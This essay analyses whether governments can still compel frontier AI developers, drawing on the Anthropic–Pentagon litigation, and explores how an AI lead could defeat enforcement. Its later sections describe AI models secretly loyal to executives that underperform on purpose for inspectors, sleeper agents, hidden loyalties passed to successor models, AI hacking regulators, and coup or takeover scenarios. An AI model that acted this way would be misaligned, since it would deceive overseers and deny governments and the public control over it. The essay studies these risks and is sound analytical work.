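On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts. One is a section of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, and the other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

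Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures in late March while she considered the case, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it hadn't given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the Title 10 definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a military system.

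The government's conduct weakened its case. By the time of the ruling, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque, and it argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. But the day after the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memorandum had justified it, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Officials were also discussing how to use Mythos in sensitive work.

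The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the opposite way on the 2018 Act. In April it had refused to suspend that designation while it heard the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic had submitted evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but the judges saw this as a contained risk to one company and did not want to manage military purchasing during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Her two colleagues were more worried about the unpredictability of AI models, and they outvoted her on 25 September.

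The ruling depended largely on the wording of the 2018 Act, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this required malicious intent, but the majority disagreed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges didn't dispute Lin's view that Title 10 requires a bad motive, or her finding that Anthropic had none. They thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The two courts did disagree about Hegseth's motive, with Lin finding that he was retaliating for criticism and the appeals court finding that he was responding to the failure of contract talks.

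Both rulings have critics. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that if the ability to manipulate a product is enough to justify a designation, the government could blacklist a cloud provider for saying it would cut off service over unpaid bills. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that the Pentagon announced its decision first and looked for reasons afterwards. On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that courts should review national security decisions but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon's need to know that its tools will work in combat seems a good reason to buy from someone else, but a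 weaker one for telling defence contractors to avoid Anthropic in non-military work.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

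### Punishing a company and making it obey

The government hurt Anthropic, which lost federal customers, and gave every defence contractor a reason to avoid Claude. But the Pentagon did not get Claude on its own terms. On 20 November, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities. The CNBC presenter put the company's value at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Fortune's figure in June was about half that. Investors evidently thought Anthropic could withstand the Pentagon's hostility.

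Anthropic immediately obeyed the June export order, which required it to stop doing something, but in February it had refused a government demand to provide something and was punished for it. Access mandates and audits also require a company to provide something, so the export order is weaker evidence that they would work than it first appears. The closest the government came to forcing Anthropic to supply a model was threatening to use the Defense Production Act. Hegseth didn't carry out that threat at the deadline, so we don't know whether a court would have upheld such an order or whether Anthropic would have obeyed it.

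The terms of 30 June suggest that officials can get round this difficulty by withholding permission to sell a model until the developer agrees to provide what they want. Like Amodei's proposal to block unsafe releases, this does little about a model that the developer keeps private. Such a developer would lose no customers, though it could lose some of its engineers if officials barred its foreign staff, as the June order did at Anthropic.

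Courts have also had limited power over the government. Lin's ruling came six months after agencies had cut Anthropic off, and it covered only one of the two designations. After the ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported. The other designation gave him a legal basis for saying so. Lin also could not make anyone buy Claude, since she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Anthropic may therefore have no military contracts even if it wins every remaining appeal.

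These limits also matter for the checks on developers, because a developer may resist an inspection order it thinks is unlawful if it doubts that a court will protect it. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies faces few clear limits and that limiting it is as urgent as regulating the companies. Someone who wants strong audits could agree, because companies are more likely to cooperate with officials who can't use what they find to retaliate against them.

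### Promises with a threat behind them

Since the summer, the Trump administration has preferred agreements to legislation. On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that they committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

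No court can penalise a company for breaking such a promise, so S is formally zero, but the companies have reason to worry about what officials might do instead. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy on AI, which he has told the government to call "super intelligence". Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, with Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor, and Michael. In an interview that month, Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

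The threat is credible coming from Michael, because companies had seen his department blacklist a supplier and the Commerce Department take two models off the world market with a letter. OpenAI had already complied with the government's request to limit GPT-5.6, although Altman posted that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." A company facing such a threat may keep a voluntary promise about as faithfully as it would obey a law.

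But threats like these make poor rules because they lack the clarity that Hadfield and Weingast think shared enforcement needs. "Cooperate with the government" could mean anything from letting auditors in to dropping limits on military use. A cloud provider or bank that would help enforce a court order against a developer could reasonably hesitate over an order that looked like part of a personal quarrel. The threat also depends on who holds office, since a new president could quickly drop both it and the task force.

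### What officials can find out

A breach of the June export order would have been impossible to miss, but officials still rely heavily on companies to tell them what happens internally.

Kupor acknowledged the problem in a CNBC interview on 12 October, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. He said the task force was considering how to verify companies' safety claims independently and would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work." He raised the possibility of independent auditors reporting to company boards while officials kept the power to check compliance and bring cases. He also said that developers must test their products before release and tell the government when something goes wrong. But if auditors report only to the board, officials can't act on their findings unless the board shares them or officials already know enough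 to ask for them.

The EU is further along, at least in law. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. The AI Office has started with the mildest of them, requests for information, so for now it still gets its information from the developers.

OpenAI's dealings with Australia show what can go wrong even when a company doesn't refuse to comply. The company was late in notifying the government of a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Until officials are notified, they may not know there is anything to investigate, and heavier penalties won't help them find it. Late notice, like a slow court case, also helps a company by leaving less time for anyone to intervene.

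### How things stand

Governments have not yet used their strongest powers over AI developers. Singh and Reuel list several, including cutting developers off from state-run power grids, state-backed cloud computing and advanced chips. They expect that threatening to cut the power could be enough to restrain a company. Developers can respond by threatening to move to another country or by making a government dependent on their services, but in 2026 no frontier developer openly defied a binding order from its home government. Anthropic came closest when it turned down a contract and then went to court.

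Governments can therefore still compel frontier AI developers, but their power is uneven. The American government can take a model off the market in a day, but European governments have no comparable power over a company based in California. The American government has had more trouble making a company hand over a model on its terms, and no government can yet be confident of learning about a model that a company wants to hide. Where compulsion works, it is because developers still need paying customers, investors, rented computers and courts that will protect them from officials.

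## How could an AI advantage put a developer beyond enforcement?

Frontier developers obeyed governments in 2026 largely because they still depended on others, such as customers, investors, cloud providers and judges. A large enough lead in AI could reduce that dependence, or make the enforcers depend on the developer instead. A developer that weighs costs and benefits complies while p × q × S is at least G, where p is the chance that anyone detects a breach, q is the chance that officials carry out the sanction, S is the cost of the sanction to the developer and G is the gain from breaking the rule. A lead could lower p, q and S, and raise G.

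### Using a model in secret

The simplest route is for a developer to keep its best model in-house. This needs no new technology, and it lowers p because fewer people are in a position to notice a breach. When a model is on sale, its users find faults and complain publicly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals, so governments and the public generally can't see it.

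The law has been slow to make up for this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found no governance of internal use, although it argued that lawyers could read some existing laws as covering it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now tells developers to describe how they have used each model, including to develop other models. But according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), the code doesn't specify what information about internal use to disclose, and developers have no standard way to report it.

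Outsiders therefore learn about hidden models mostly from insiders, as Mills did. If 50 employees know their company has hidden a model from inspectors, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 92%. If AI does most of the work and only five people know, the chance is about 23%. Both figures assume that the employees decide independently. People who share an office and own company stock probably don't, so the true chances are likely lower.

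In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how the number of people involved could shrink. AI companies now need many human researchers, who need access to the strongest models. Once AI can do the research, a few executives could direct it alone. If the models were loyal to those executives, they could deliberately underperform when inspectors tested them, so even inspectors with access might not learn what the models could do.

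Large models need large data centres, which are hard to hide. Officials can work out how much computing a company has from its chip purchases and electricity use, but not what it is running. Replacing staff with AI could make a company easier to inspect. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and automatically create records. But the company keeps those records, so inspectors would need a way to make it hand them over unaltered.

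### Moving faster than inspectors and courts

Inspectors learn less from an audit when the model is changing quickly. If AI systems took over most AI research and made progress ten times as fast, an inspector who visits once a year would miss up to ten years' worth of progress, at the old rate, between visits. Ten years ago, in 2016, the most celebrated AI system was a program that had beaten a champion at Go, and no chatbot could write a usable essay. Knowledge of those systems would be of little use in judging today's. To keep up as well as before, the inspector would have to visit about every five weeks.

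Faster progress lowers p, because a developer may get what it wants from a breach before the next inspection. It also raises G, because each month of delay is worth more. An expected penalty of $810 million outweighs the gain from about eight months of refusing inspectors if refusal is worth $100 million a month, but from less than four weeks if faster progress makes it worth $1 billion a month.

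Lawsuits would have the same problem. Google's rivals were still waiting for its search data 21 months after a judge ruled against the company. If progress were ten times as fast, those 21 months would bring more than 17 years of progress at the old rate. Companies also tend to use models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought's coup report notes that a delay of months could mean an enormous gap in ability once progress accelerates.

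Speed protects a developer much less from an emergency order. In June the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market almost overnight, although it could do so only because it knew the models existed. Inspectors could also speed up by working inside the company all year or by using AI to read its records, but they could keep pace only if their own AI were good enough. Researchers disagree about whether AI research could ever speed up tenfold.

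### Needing the developer's AI for protection

Police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, and Cotra argues that they will increasingly need AI to protect people from AI. This is already true to some extent in software security, where AI systems can find so many flaws in important software that its developers need AI to find and patch them quickly enough. She expects that auditors may need AI to catch AI-assisted fraud, and that armed forces will eventually depend on AI completely.

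While several companies sell AI systems of similar quality, the police can use one company's AI to guard against another's. But if one company pulled far ahead, its rivals' systems might offer little protection against its own. In Cotra's example, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude."

A government's reliance on a developer lowers q. Suppose a developer's AI guards a country's electricity grid against hackers. The developer turns away inspectors, and a regulator wants to seize its servers in response, but the same servers run the grid's defences. Even if the developer makes no threats, a minister who would be willing to fine the company might not risk a blackout to get inspectors in.

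Cotra describes two ways a company could escape enforcement. It might sell its AI to the government but train it to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, which would be like having foreign double agents run the government. Or it might keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the armed forces, leaving the state unable to defend itself even though it didn't rely on the company.

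A state might still be able to enforce the law against the leading developer by using AI from rival firms. The leading companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and a state with the second-best AI would also have police, soldiers and satellites. The state could also keep its own copy of the developer's AI. Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off when the Pentagon used it, so a state with such a copy could punish the developer and still have the AI's protection. The copy would gradually become outdated, though, and officials would have to be confident that it had no hidden loyalties.

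The developer would also still need chips, electricity, land and staff, all of which are under some government's jurisdiction. Officers could disconnect a data centre without an advanced model. So a state that relied on a developer's AI would probably still be physically able to punish the developer, but that reliance could make officials unwilling to. The Pentagon's decision to do without Claude suggests that reliance on any one company was still fairly low in 2026.

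### Replacing people who can refuse

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups argues that this dependence has always spread power through society, and that advanced AI could end it. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, several military commanders refused orders that an AI system trained to obey him without question would have followed.

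An AI developer's own staff are among the people who can refuse to cooperate with it. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and the board gave in within days. If AI could do the employees' jobs, such a threat would do the company little harm, so S would fall. An executive who wanted to defy a court would also have less reason to worry that engineers might refuse to help.

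People who work for enforcers can also refuse to go along with a developer. If banks, regulators and police forces replaced their staff with AI from one developer, that developer might be able to stop those institutions from acting, which would lower q. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar distinguish openly loyal systems, which everyone knows will put a leader's orders first, from secretly loyal ones. Secret loyalty could spread from one model to the next if a chief executive ordered an obedient AI workforce to build a model with a hidden loyalty to the executive. That model could build its successor in the same way, and a later model could end up in a government department.

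Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until a chosen moment. The coup report said in 2025 that this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Hidden loyalties could become easier to insert and harder to detect if AI did the work, particularly if the developer's AI were much better than the auditors'.

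A developer might need only a few loyal systems. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to. Plotters may seize a radio station and announce that they have won, or gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Most soldiers might prefer the old government, but none wants to be alone on the losing side.

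Davidson therefore thinks that if a tenth of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal and the rest did nothing during a crisis, that tenth could be enough. Enforcement against a company might fail similarly, since banks and agencies also watch each other before they act. If the AI systems at two large banks stalled over an order to freeze a developer's accounts, other banks might wait too.

But enforcers would have to give these jobs to AI first. They could keep people in the most important posts and buy from several companies, so that any AI secretly loyal to its developer would affect only part of the system. Human soldiers have also been a strong check so far. Davidson says mature democracies have been fairly robust against military coups, and that American soldiers are very strongly opposed to breaking the law. Cotra proposes training AI to refuse illegal orders, which might make it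 a more reliable check than frightened or ambitious people.

### Abilities that nobody else has

A developer could also use its AI directly against enforcers, by hacking them, outmanoeuvring them, turning the public against them or building weapons. The danger that Forethought's coup report describes arises when only a few people have these abilities. If many groups had them, they could keep each other in check.

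The clearest recent evidence on hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and told models to take control of the company's research computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models did so in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

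The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, that AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections, and that a configuration error gave the models more access than AISI intended. The models also ran without their usual safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could autonomously break into some British companies' networks.

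A developer with this ability could try to read a regulator's case files and find out when inspectors were coming, which would lower p. It could also try to disable the systems a bank uses to freeze accounts, which would lower q. Either would be a serious crime, and officials who discovered it would probably be more determined to act. Officers can also deliver a court order on paper and unplug a server by hand.

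OpenAI didn't have sole use of these abilities, either. A British government body was running the models with their cyber safeguards off, so at least one state had seen what they could do. The public had much less access. OpenAI says that when it tested attempts to get round Astra's cyber safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests. Haigh expects openly published models to reach a comparable level during 2027. On present evidence, a developer might have an ability like this to itself for months rather than years.

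*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a large set of experiments on persuasion. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

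The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. But the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

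Persuasion matters to enforcement because elected officials may back down if voters take the developer's side. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a company supplying persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions its models argue for, even if everyone had equal access to them. But the participants in their study were volunteers who had agreed to a conversation of about 14 minutes, and few voters would give a company that much time. The models in the study came from four companies, so a government or a rival could also use AI to argue the other side.

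There is much less evidence about strategy and weapons. AI could help a developer find legal loopholes and allies in parliament, or drag out a lawsuit while its lead grew. All of this would be legal, and large companies already do it with human lawyers and lobbyists. On weapons, Forethought's coup report argues that one company's AI could put more work into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. In one of its scenarios, a government tries to break up a company, and the company responds by ordering its robots to build an army of tiny drones.

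It is a lot to assume that the company in the drone scenario already has a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. Building them would take land, minerals and electricity, and a government would have years to notice. A private army now takes many people a long time to build, so it is almost impossible to hide. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar answer that AI could eventually do the design and manufacturing with no human workers to raise the alarm. Until robots can do most factory work, building a drone army is probably the least likely way for a developer to escape enforcement.

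### When the state holds the model

A company might also stop being separate from the state that would punish it. In a reply to Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch thought it much more likely that governments would take over AI companies, in whole or in part, and that the executive branch would control model releases and the values that developers train into their AI.

Some people want governments to nationalize AI companies. Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that oligarchs shouldn't control it. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Altman said in March that he had long thought it might be better if building human-level AI "were a government project", though he didn't think this very likely as things stood. There are also proposals for partial public ownership.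 Buntz reported in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (2026) that Trump had promised to look into having AI companies give the public a stake. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares.

If the US government owned a frontier developer outright, a regulator who tried to punish it would be acting against their own superiors. The Justice Department, which would normally take the developer to court, also contains the marshals who carry out judges' orders. The president could keep q close to zero even if detection were certain and the legal penalties severe. Other officials could still object, and a judge could still rule against the government, but they would have trouble making it obey.

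A government that owned half of the developer's shares would bear half the cost of any fine it imposed and receive half the profit from any breach, so it would have less reason to enforce the rules. But it would be able to vote on company decisions and would probably see more of the company's records, which would raise p.

Officials can also use a company's AI without owning any of it. Forethought's policy paper predicts that governments will use frontier AI in areas where they have exclusive powers, such as the armed forces, intelligence and law enforcement. AI companies are poorly placed to police this use because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data, and legislators often lack the access and expertise to do it. If AI also replaced the officials and soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order, hardly anyone would be left to object.

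According to Davidson in AXRP, leaders who want to remove checks on their power currently need the support of many people, so they have to justify each step. If AI carried out their orders, they could do without many of these supporters. He adds that current American law might allow military robots to be programmed simply to obey the president. If so, an outside enforcer would have trouble even identifying a breach.

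Trump's Super Intelligence Force combines some of these roles. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that he wants it to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Two of its leaders come from national intelligence and the Pentagon, which use AI, and another chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is supposed to police the companies that sell it. The force reports to the president and has 120 days to recommend what part the government should play in overseeing AI. The roles are far from fully merged, because courts, Congress and voters remain outside the force. But an official in such a group might hesitate to punish a company whose model a colleague needed.

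When a government takes over a powerful company, people who have a say in that government can be better off. After the Crown took over the East India Company's territory in 1858, ministers had to answer to Parliament for how they ran it. But Indians had no vote in Parliament, so they had exchanged one unaccountable ruler for another. Nationalising an AI developer would put foreigners in a similar position, since their own governments would have to confront a state rather than a company.

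### How small changes add up

A developer doesn't have to go far down any of these routes before enforcement starts to weaken. For example, a developer might have an 80% chance of being caught and, if caught, a 90% chance of a sanction that would cost it $10 billion. The expected penalty is $7.2 billion, which is a good reason not to commit a breach worth $3 billion. Greater secrecy could then reduce the chance of detection to 60%. If officials had come to rely on the developer's AI, they might be a little more reluctant to act, reducing the chance of a sanction to 70%. The developer would also lose less if employees left in protest, because AI could do some of their work, so the sanction might cost it only $8 billion. Together, these changes would cut the expected penalty to about $3.4 billion, only slightly more than the breach is worth.

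None of these figures has fallen by more than a quarter, but the expected penalty has fallen by more than half, to about $3.4 billion. If faster progress also raises the value of the breach to $4 billion, the developer has reason to break the rule, even though it has no decisive strategic advantage and the government could still seize its servers. Rules with small penalties would probably fail first, so a company that would never resist a seizure might already be ignoring requests for documents.

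The changes can also reinforce each other. A developer that does its research in secret can build a larger lead before anyone reacts, and a larger lead makes it harder for the state to find another supplier.

Enforcers can respond before the changes go too far. In the example, better protection for whistleblowers might raise the chance of detection back to 80%. The expected penalty would then be about $4.5 billion, and the developer would again have reason to comply. But if the chance of a sanction had fallen to 10%, the same reform would raise the expected penalty to only $640 million.

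## How large a lead would that take, and how likely is one?

Frontier developers have mostly been a few months apart, which seems too close for any of them to escape a government's reach, but the same lead in months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates that the best score has lately risen by about 15 points a year. At that pace, a three-month lead over the nearest rival is 3.75 points. Suppose AI then takes over AI research, and both companies come to progress ten times as fast, with the rival still three months behind. Three months would then bring as much progress as 30 months did before, so the lead would be 37.5 points. That is almost the 41-point gap on Epoch's index between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, released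 in September 2026.

The tenfold speedup is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has seen AI research speed up that much. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses estimates that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. A three-month lead would then be worth 9 to 18 months of progress at the earlier pace. Better software accounts for only about half of AI's improvement, and much of the rest comes from adding computing power. If the software half sped up tenfold and the other half didn't speed up, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast, and a three-month lead would be worth about 21 points.

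The result depends even more on how soon the rival gets the leader's improvements and speeds up too. The lead grows to 37.5 points if the rival reaches each stage three months after the leader. If the new methods spread immediately and both companies speed up together, the lead stays at 3.75 points, which the rival can cover in nine days at its new speed.

### Ahead of rivals, one state or every state

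A developer leads its rivals whenever it has the best model. That lead may not affect enforcement, since a judge doesn't need the best model to freeze a bank account.

To be beyond its own state's control, a developer must be able to defeat the sanctions of the government where its staff, offices and most of its computers are. The relevant lead is the gap between the developer's AI and the best AI the government can use without the developer's permission. That includes models from rival companies and any copies of the developer's AI that the government runs itself. A developer whose AI is far ahead of what the public can use could therefore be only slightly ahead of its government.

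Escaping the control of all states together is much harder. Foreign governments have their own armies, some have nuclear weapons, and several control things a developer needs. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A developer that had escaped American law might still have to satisfy Taiwan and the Netherlands. A developer that no combination of states could stop would be close to having a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

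### Can a leader keep its discoveries to itself?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the gap between AI projects with the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is months behind, the frontrunner finishes before anyone else starts. If it lasts for years, several projects will probably go through it at once. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale thinks today's language models suggest a takeoff of months to years, which makes a decisive advantage less likely.

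Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even a slow takeoff might give one developer a decisive advantage. He assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier, because new ships and aircraft made the old ones useless. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead shrinks to between about four months and three years, and technology companies often have leads that long.

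A leading company could use everyone else's published research while hiding its own, so it wouldn't have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research did, and noted that the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the American atomic bomb project, still needed four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even if the takeoff was slow.

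Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of this argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. He illustrated the difference with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind behind both cars provides most of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Public research would act like that wind if, for example, it supplied 90% of the leader's new ideas. The nine-day lead above is an extreme case of this shrinking time lead.

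The review didn't persuade him that a decisive lead was impossible. He thought a company would probably gain one if it did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. How long the lead lasted would then depend on how much of the progress happened in secret.

So far, developers haven't kept their best ideas secret for long. Pimpale observes that researchers often change employers and take what they know with them. OpenAI's o1 model worked through problems step by step before answering, and Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek's R1 soon did the same.

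The lead in released models also changes hands quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar environments. In July 2026 the foundation reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30%, the highest score until then. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the foundation's standard set-up. On a broader index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first on 7 September, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of both by the end of the month.

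These rankings are good evidence that leads in released models are short, but weak evidence about models that companies keep to themselves. Mills's sources described unreleased models far stronger than the public ones. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff, and Pimpale suspects that researchers will move and talk less freely once governments treat AI secrets as a matter of national security. If that happened, a company could build a large lead before the rankings showed it.

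### Is AI research speeding itself up?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security, more than half of the system's successful attempts at tasks of four to eight hours needed human help.

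A company's research speeds up by less than these shares might suggest. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to leave no more than a tenth of the original work at the old pace. Experiments are an obvious obstacle, because an AI system that thinks of a hundred new training methods still needs computers to try them on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of released models.

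Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. They use elasticities, which measure how much one thing changes, in per cent, when another rises by 1%. Their basic condition is

a + b × c > 1

where a is how much better algorithms directly help researchers find further improvements, b is how much more capable AI helps them do so, and c is how much better algorithms raise AI's capability. For example, if a is 0.2, b is 0.5 and c is 1, the total is 0.7. When algorithms become 1% more efficient, researchers then find improvements only 0.7% faster. The growth rate falls, and progress slows down unless the company keeps adding people and computers. If the total were 1.3, each improvement would make the next proportional gain come sooner.

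On their rough calibration, acceleration sustains itself if each one-point rise in the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since companies introduced coding agents, so the feedback from AI to AI research is about three-fifths as strong as needed. If the feedback stayed at that strength, the same model implies that it would still multiply the growth from added staff and computers by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5. But progress would eventually fade if the company stopped adding staff and computers.

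The 9% is a rough estimate, based partly on how much engineers say AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues believe it has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. This may also be hard to spot. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to show that AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying.

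Even a real acceleration could be brief. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half the original computing power, and the gains would stop there. Acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve quickly at tasks with results that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without becoming much better at running factories or persuading voters. A developer with a narrow lead might be able to break into a regulator's computers but still depend on the regulator's country.

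### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might come to dominate every other state through economic growth if AI could do nearly all work, because it could then turn its output into more workers. In the simplest model in Davidson's Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so without trade the largest economy would eventually produce almost all of the world's output. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

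If the other countries trade with one another, they can grow as a single bloc, and the leader would have to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could reach about 70% if AI did for its share of world output what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain's.

Even then, other countries could copy the leader's technology, an objection Davidson finds fairly convincing. American companies would compete to sell AI services overseas, and most of the factories using them would be abroad. To outgrow other countries, the leader would have to make a concerted effort to stop its inventions spreading, which would mean blocking sales its own companies wanted to make. Davidson thinks a coalition of allies trying to leave authoritarian countries behind is the most likely group to do this.

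A single company would be better coordinated than a country, but it would start with far less. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before rivals match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake that, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double at first, which would leave the company with $1.7 trillion. He later wrote that much more capable AI could speed this up and make the scenario more plausible, but he still called it unlikely.

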